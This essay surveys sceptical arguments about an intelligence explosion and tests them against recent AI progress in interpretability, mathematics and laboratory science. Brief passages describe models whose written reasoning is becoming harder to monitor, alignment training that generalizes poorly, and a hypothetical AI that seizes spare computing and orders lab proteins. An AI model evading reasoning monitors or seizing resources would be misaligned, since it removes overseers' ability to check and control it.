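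Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts troubled Hofstadter. He did not endorse them, but he thought experts should examine them seriously instead of ignoring them. His essay "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity" appeared in 2005 in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a volume honouring Holland in the Santa Fe Institute's book series. The volume grew out of a 1999 celebration at the University of Michigan, and Melanie Mitchell was one of its four editors.

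He also did not want them to come true. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quotes a 2008 interview in which he said that a world with AI would be too alien for him and that he preferred computers to be "still very very stupid". He thought that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, they would certainly "spell the end of human life". In the same interview he said he would have been upset if AI had come close to human intelligence, because that would have suggested that human minds were not very deep.

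In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter still found language models empty. He and a colleague had asked GPT-3 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, and it gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. A year later, after the release of GPT-4, he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought computers could match people in principle, but this had seemed too distant to worry about. He now expected AI to leave humanity far behind, perhaps quite soon, and to become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

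The transformer's design was one surprise for him, because he had thought that deep thinking needed loops, and a transformer passes signals in only one direction. But a language model adds each word it produces to its input before producing the next, so the text creates a loop that the network itself lacks.

Hofstadter's change of mind is weak evidence about dates, since he had no method for forecasting them and had already been wrong about chess. It is better evidence of how impressive the new systems were. He knew the old arguments against machine intelligence well and badly wanted them to be true, so wishful thinking cannot explain why he gave them up. He still disliked some of what the systems wrote, and in July 2023 he published a scathing review of an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

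### Mitchell's barrier of meaning

Mitchell studied under both Hofstadter and Holland. In the 1980s she and Hofstadter built Copycat, a program that solved letter puzzles by analogy. In one puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the program has to change *ijk* in a similar way. Many small routines competed to find patterns, partly at random, and their combined activity produced an answer such as *ijl*. Copycat's behaviour was emergent, but Mitchell and Hofstadter had written the routines and chosen the concepts.

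Mitchell has been more consistently sceptical than Hofstadter. In a 2018 New York Times essay, she borrowed the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota's phrase "barrier of meaning". She argued that AI systems made strange mistakes because they did not understand their data, and that more data alone would not fix this. For example, an image program could recognise a school bus but fail to recognise it when it was turned on its side.

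She also tried to measure the gap. In 2023 she and her colleagues published ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". People solved 91% of them, and GPT-4, working from a text version, solved about a third. Two years later her group tested newer models that reason at length before answering, and the best of them matched people's accuracy on the text version. But when the group asked for the rule behind each answer, the models' rules relied more often than people's on superficial features that happened to work.

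In 2018 she pointed to tasks that machines failed, and by 2025 she was asking whether they succeeded for the right reasons. That question is still useful, because a model that relies on superficial features may fail when those features change. But it concerns a narrower gap than the one she started with, and the gap in accuracy closed much faster than her 2018 essay suggested it would.

### What counts as emergence in a language model

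AI researchers began to use the word "emergence" in 2022 for abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, and two colleagues objected in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) that this is not what complexity scientists mean. They hold that a system has an emergent property only if a new, shorter description of the system still predicts its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict how water will flow through a pipe from its pressure and density, without following a single molecule.

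This definition requires a working model, which is close to what Yudkowsky had demanded in 2007, but nothing sudden. One of the best-known sudden jumps is in three-digit addition. The last column below shows how often a model would have to get a single digit right, assuming three-digit answers and independent errors across digits.

| Parameters | Sums correct | Single digits correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
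| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Accuracy on whole sums jumps between the last two models. Accuracy on single digits rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models, and about 13 points per doubling after that. The jump comes from counting an answer as wrong unless every digit is right. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues raised this objection in 2023, though other researchers doubt that it applies to every case.

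Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In a "knowledge-out" system, such as a fluid, complexity comes from interactions between identical molecules that follow simple rules. Language models are "knowledge-in" systems, because their training data already contains an enormous amount of structure and training adjusts every parameter separately. A surprising ability may therefore have been in the data all along, so researchers have to look inside the model, not just at its behaviour, to determine whether the ability is emergent.

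Krakauer and colleagues' most interesting case is a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers could still read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, which looks like a compact model of the game. Krakauer and colleagues reply that it may be only a large collection of rules of thumb, and that there is only weak evidence that the network uses it. They seem too strict on the last point, because when the researchers altered the internal board, the network's predictions mostly changed to fit the altered position.

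Krakauer and colleagues are even more sceptical about intelligence, which they define as doing more with less. A calculator is very capable, but they would not call it intelligent, because it cannot turn one of its methods into another. People can learn from a single sentence. In one experiment, monkeys had to learn a hidden rule by laborious trial and error, while people who heard an explanation formed the same pattern of brain activity within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated this kind of learning in a language model. But models do follow new instructions immediately, and it is not obvious what further test they would have to pass.

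They compared language models unfavourably with a gifted mathematician, who explains a great deal with a few ideas. Models have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. A proof can be long and wasteful, so this does not refute the definition, but it shows that the definition does little to limit what machines can do. Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, even if its methods are inelegant. Efficiency would still affect the speed of an explosion, because a system that needs vast amounts of data for each new skill improves more slowly and at greater cost.

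### How well developers understand their models

Developers grow the parameters of a language model and then study the result, much as biologists study an organism. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another computed that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even those accounts covered only part of what the model did.

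Hopes of a complete account have since faded. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into components, but has moved substantially towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Two of the best-equipped groups in the field thus no longer make full understanding their main goal, though they changed course for practical reasons, which does not prove that it is impossible.

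Such work is increasingly needed because developers have relied on reading what models write while they reason. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Training also gives developers less control over a model's character than over its skills. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Loosemore predicted this kind of gap between local changes and overall behaviour. The gap is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a self-improving AI will keep its goals, because good behaviour in tested situations may not carry over to new ones.

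Experiments can still bring improvement. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and violations of privacy, one at a time. For each, it searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to do better on public benchmarks. It found fixes for all ten that did not make the models less capable. No one had to derive the effect of a change in advance, so this is much closer to Loosemore's programme than to Yudkowsky's. The better scores are progress, but they do not establish how the models will behave in situations that no benchmark covers.

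## Why intelligence may depend on experiments and society

Claude could test its fixes for badly behaved models on benchmarks, which run inside a computer, but researchers who want to cure a disease or build a fusion plant have to test their ideas in the physical world, usually with other people's help. Kevin Kelly, Francis Heylighen and Cosma Shalizi all objected to the picture of the Singularity as the work of one brilliant machine, because they thought much of what we call intelligence belongs to a larger system. For Kelly that system included experiments, for Heylighen it was a network of people and computers, and for Shalizi it included markets and bureaucracies.

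### Kelly's "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, a short essay from late 2008, Kelly accepted more of the Singularity than most sceptics did. He saw nothing to prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one, possibly long before 2045. He then imagined that such an AI appeared on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

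Advocates had described an AI that takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours more, and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly thought this story confused intelligence with work. He used "thinkism" for the belief that a mind can solve any problem by thinking about it hard enough, and gave examples of where it would fail:

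- Nobody can learn how cells age just by reading the existing papers. The necessary data do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years.
- Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.
- An AI could not get from the records of past fusion experiments to a working reactor in a day.

Kelly agreed that AI could speed up science and simulate cells, but he argued that somebody would have to check the simulations against real cells, which grow at their own pace. He therefore expected no instant discoveries in the first "minute, hour, day or year" after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

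Max More had made a similar point in Hanson's 1998 discussion, and he included organisations among the things that would slow a fast mind down. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and partners, and would have to work at its partners' speed. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. The one exception he allowed was that physical change could come quickly if advanced robots and nanotechnology arrived before the superintelligence.

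To refute Kelly, an AI would have to solve a large problem about the physical world using only existing data. The protein story is a partial test. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, after biologists had worked on the problem for fifty years. It could predict a shape in minutes or hours, whereas measuring one can take months or years. This counts against Kelly, who had treated the story as absurd. However, AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured and published since the 1970s. It also did not predict whether a drug that fits a protein will cure a patient.

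### How much faster thinking can help

Suppose thinking takes up a share f of a project's time, and everything else, such as experiments and building work, takes up the rest. If thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast thought only doubles the project's speed. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967.

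| Thinking's share of the time | Thinking twice as fast | Thinking 10 times as fast | Infinitely fast thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is an extreme case. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on the vaccine's design two days later. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence came out. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved about 0.6% of that time.

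The same case shows that the time spent on work other than thinking isn't fixed. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop. Governments and companies beat that record by overlapping the stages of the trials and building up production before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Amdahl's law gives a ceiling only if the other work stays the same. If a better thinker also needed a tenth as many experiments, a project that was half thinking could go up to 20 times as fast.

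### Fewer experiments, or more at once

Kelly's critics thought a superintelligence would also reduce the experimental work needed. The blog post *Think Twice* (2013) responds to him with four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, learn more from it, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones first.

It argues that people often miss discoveries that are within their reach. The Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. People had lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. A cleverer observer might have needed no new data. These cases are weak evidence of how many such discoveries remain, since millions of trained people are now looking for them.

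In May 2008, Yudkowsky went much further, writing that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. That qualification supports much of Kelly's argument, because Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same fall for an apple, and no amount of thought about the apple could decide between them. Einstein finished his theory in 1915, but astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of May 1919 to measure how much the Sun bends starlight.

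Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed to find an explanation, but it can't remove the need for them. Suppose there are a million possible explanations and only one is right. Testing them one by one takes about 500,000 tests on average, while a researcher who can always devise a test that rules out half of the remaining explanations needs only 20. Nobody, however clever, can guarantee success with fewer than 20 yes-or-no tests, because 19 tests have only about half a million possible combinations of results.

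*Think Twice* also points out that many people recognise Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already know his face. Picking one familiar face out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, whereas learning a new face takes far more.

Running experiments in parallel helps most when none depends on another's result. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that runs 1,536 chemical tests at once. Suppose a chemist with a similar machine wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 doses, and each test shows whether that dose is above or below the one tested.

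| Tests at once | Rounds needed | Tests in all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

With 31 tests at once, the chemist finishes five times as fast. Running 1,023 at once only doubles that speed, and no number of machines can make the work shorter than a single round. If a round is a five-year trial in patients, the answer takes at least five years. This limit helps explain why the number of new drugs per research dollar kept falling after companies adopted robotic screening in the 1990s, since a drug typically spends six or seven years in trials on people.

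*Think Twice* cites the Second World War as proof that research can speed up sharply, listing radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and computers. Engineers had built working radar and a jet engine before the war, so the list exaggerates the effect. The atomic bomb is a better example because it was built less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. But over 90% of the Manhattan Project's budget went to building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium. To repeat this, an AI would need to command workers and materials on the same scale.

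Simulation is the most promising way around Kelly's objection, at least where scientists already know the relevant laws. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a program in a simulator to control the magnets of a fusion reactor. The program then held and shaped the hot gas in a real reactor without further training. Physicists understand how magnets shape the gas well enough for this to work. Nobody can yet simulate a whole human body accurately enough to replace a drug trial, and building such a simulator would take many experiments.

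### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics hardly depends on the world outside the computer. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a program such as Lean can check a fully formal proof without human help, so thinking takes up nearly all of the research time.

AI has advanced extremely fast in mathematics. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked the best models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution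 of prime numbers.

In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Only 42% of the results came with complete machine-checked proofs. People still had to read the others, and OpenAI soon withdrew three results and repaired 14. Even in mathematics, then, some of the work has moved from finding proofs to checking them.

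Kelly wrote that without experiments an intelligence can have "thoughts but not results". A proof is both a thought and a result, so his rule does not apply to mathematics, and his forecast that there would be no instant discoveries fails there. He could still ask what AI's proofs have changed outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them would find new uses for those ideas, some practical. That would take time, unless AI also understands and applies the ideas.

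Laboratory science looks closer to what Kelly expected. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. For someone who works 50 hours a week, that is like getting 16% more done. But many reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

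Amdahl's law predicts this pattern when ideas become faster to generate but not to test. Codreanu told an interviewer in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that "discovery is still constrained" by tasks that AI may not yet do very well. A longer backlog of hypotheses helps only if a person or program can tell which are best, so that a scientist with a hundred can test the best five instead of the only five available.

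In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but faster reading and writing will do little for experiments that have to wait for cells to grow.

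Robots may eventually do more of the waiting and handling that experiments require. In 2023, researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had sped up the experiments, but the laboratory still lacked a reliable way to interpret the results.

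### Heylighen's global brain

Kelly accepted that a smarter-than-human mind could exist but denied that it could transform the world at once. Heylighen doubted that such a mind could develop on its own. His paper *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had published a careful version of Good's argument in 2010. Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on a rich, continuous exchange with the outside world through the senses and the body, which a program improving itself in isolation would lack. He expected superhuman intelligence to come instead from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "Global Brain".

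In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (Heylighen), he had already described how the network might learn through *stigmergy*, in which agents unintentionally help one another by changing their shared surroundings. An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail, other ants follow and strengthen it, and the colony ends up with a good route. Similarly, when people link to a useful web page, search engines rank it higher. Heylighen compared this with how the brain works. He also noted that a growth curve of von Foerster's type would reach a singularity around 2040, and interpreted that date as the transition to the Global Brain.

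AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at Go in isolation in 2017, is a test case for the first half of Heylighen's argument. It was given the rules of Go but no human games, and after three days of playing against itself it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. So a closed system can far surpass people if it contains a complete and accurate set of rules. Heylighen could reply that the world does not come with such rules, which is true of biology but less true of mathematics or programming.

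Language models are a harder case for Heylighen. They had no bodies and learned mainly from text, yet *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) credits them with "remarkable intelligence" and far more knowledge than any individual has. In early 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 50 times as much data as the largest language models had read. But blind children learn to talk and reason well without any of that visual data, so the size of this gap cannot matter very much.

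The models learned a great deal about the world indirectly, through the writing of people who had bodies and ran experiments. This fits better with Heylighen's view that intelligence is distributed than with his view that it needs senses. It also weakens his objection to an explosion, since a machine that has absorbed much of what humanity has written starts with knowledge of the world. The early rationalists also didn't imagine that a superintelligence would stay cut off from the world, and the AI in the protein story sends emails and orders supplies.

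The second half of his argument implies that people and machines should do better together than either does alone. For several years after Deep Blue's victory, human players working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but that advantage has since largely disappeared. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments tested small teams on set tasks, so they do not rule out a global brain, but people may contribute less to one as AI improves.

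A larger group is not necessarily more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter wrote that he saw no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is. The link depends on how similar their mistakes are. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60% of the time. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for copies of one AI than for people, because the copies start with identical knowledge and habits.

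Heylighen's 2026 paper also disputes the claim by Omohundro and others that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power and remove obstacles. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, and the real world offers far more possibilities. Heylighen argues that an AI with a single goal would be overwhelmed by them. Language models avoid this by continuing text in ways that people would find plausible, and so they take on human values along with human knowledge.

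Heylighen's chess example undermines his argument. Programs play superb chess without examining 10⁸⁸ games, and AlphaGo Zero learned which Go moves were worth considering from winning and losing alone, without needing human values. Likewise, an AI would not have to list every possible obstacle to deal with the one in front of it. Heylighen is right that learning from human text gives models some human values, but this does not establish that they will keep those values after further training for a narrow goal.

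### Shalizi's singularity in the past

Shalizi moved the whole event into history. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post, he wrote that the Singularity had already happened. We call it the industrial revolution, and it was over by the end of 1918. He went through the usual signs one by one:

- technology that grows exponentially and that nobody can predict far ahead
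- a disorienting change in how people live, think and organise themselves
- the end of age-old limits of distance and time
- a fusion of people with machines
- enormous, inhuman systems that process information and control events
- a relentless tendency of those systems to expand

The inhuman systems were markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi described them as "ceaselessly calculating" and indifferent even to the people who make them up, though he did not consider them intelligent in the way people are. He introduced the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory.

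Some Extropians had thought along similar lines. On their list in September 1998, Damien Sullivan argued that Western markets already produce superintelligences. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a chief executive's decisions rest on more information processing than any one mind could do. Sullivan concluded that machines smarter than humans would make this process more efficient without changing its nature. Hanson called this the right way to think about the subject. He added that people in a market can judge a new kind of mind without a theory of intelligence, by what others will pay for its work.

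New AI systems can do little to confirm or refute Shalizi's claim, because the evidence for it is historical. Economic history supports part of it, because the economy has grown far faster since industrialization than it did in the farming era. The industrial revolution therefore counts as a surge, and perhaps as a limit to prediction. It was not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because people, rather than the machines themselves, designed better steam engines.

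A past singularity also does not rule out another. Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, counts farming and industry as earlier breaks and expects machine intelligence to bring a more dramatic one. Calling a market superintelligent also does not help answer how fast things can change. A market of people responds at the speed of people. If software did most of the buying, selling and inventing, the market could respond much faster, although its factories and deliveries would still take time.

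### Language models as a social technology

In March 2025 Shalizi extended his idea to AI in a *Science* article with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. They argued that large models are best understood as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and not as intelligent agents in the making. All of these compress what many people know so that others can use it. A price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know about a product, official statistics reduce complicated lives to a few categories, and a language model condenses an enormous body of writing. On this view, people should ask what the summaries leave out and who gains or loses from them, as they would with any new institution.

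Gopnik had some experimental support for the distinction. In 2023 she and two colleagues asked people and language models which they would use to draw a circle without a compass: a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the most closely associated with drawing, but the teapot has a round base. Children aged three to seven chose the teapot more often than the models did. The researchers concluded that the models were good at passing on what people already knew but poor at discovering new uses for things. The models they tested are now several generations old.

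The main difficulty for the 2025 article is that something can be both a social technology and an agent. A company organises people's knowledge, but it also makes plans and competes. Language models now carry out long projects with little supervision. Developers also train them on problems with checkable answers, such as code and proofs, so they learn some things by trial and error that no one had written down. Even a good summary of existing mathematics would not normally contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Farrell and his co-authors could answer that the models built the proof from ideas in the human literature, but human mathematicians also build their proofs from ideas in that literature.

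The evidence supports their view better on the range of ideas that models produce. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, describes a test where 6,749 scientists judged research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. Models that didn't reason before answering kept proposing similar ideas, which Evans calls a "hivemind". Reasoning models proposed a wider range of ideas, so at least part of the problem shrinks as models improve. But none of them proposed without prompting that an effect might not exist, which human researchers do more readily.

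The scientists' ratings are an imperfect guide to which ideas are good. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be right than whether it was new. Other AI models could not replace them as judges, because the models agreed with them only weakly. Someone has to run the experiments to find out which ideas are true, as Kelly would have said.

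Evans also examined 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, papers reported far fewer findings of no effect, and the range of ideas narrowed. The timing alone does not prove that ChatGPT caused these changes. If the trend continues, the backlog will get worse because laboratories will waste time repeating experiments that have already failed elsewhere.
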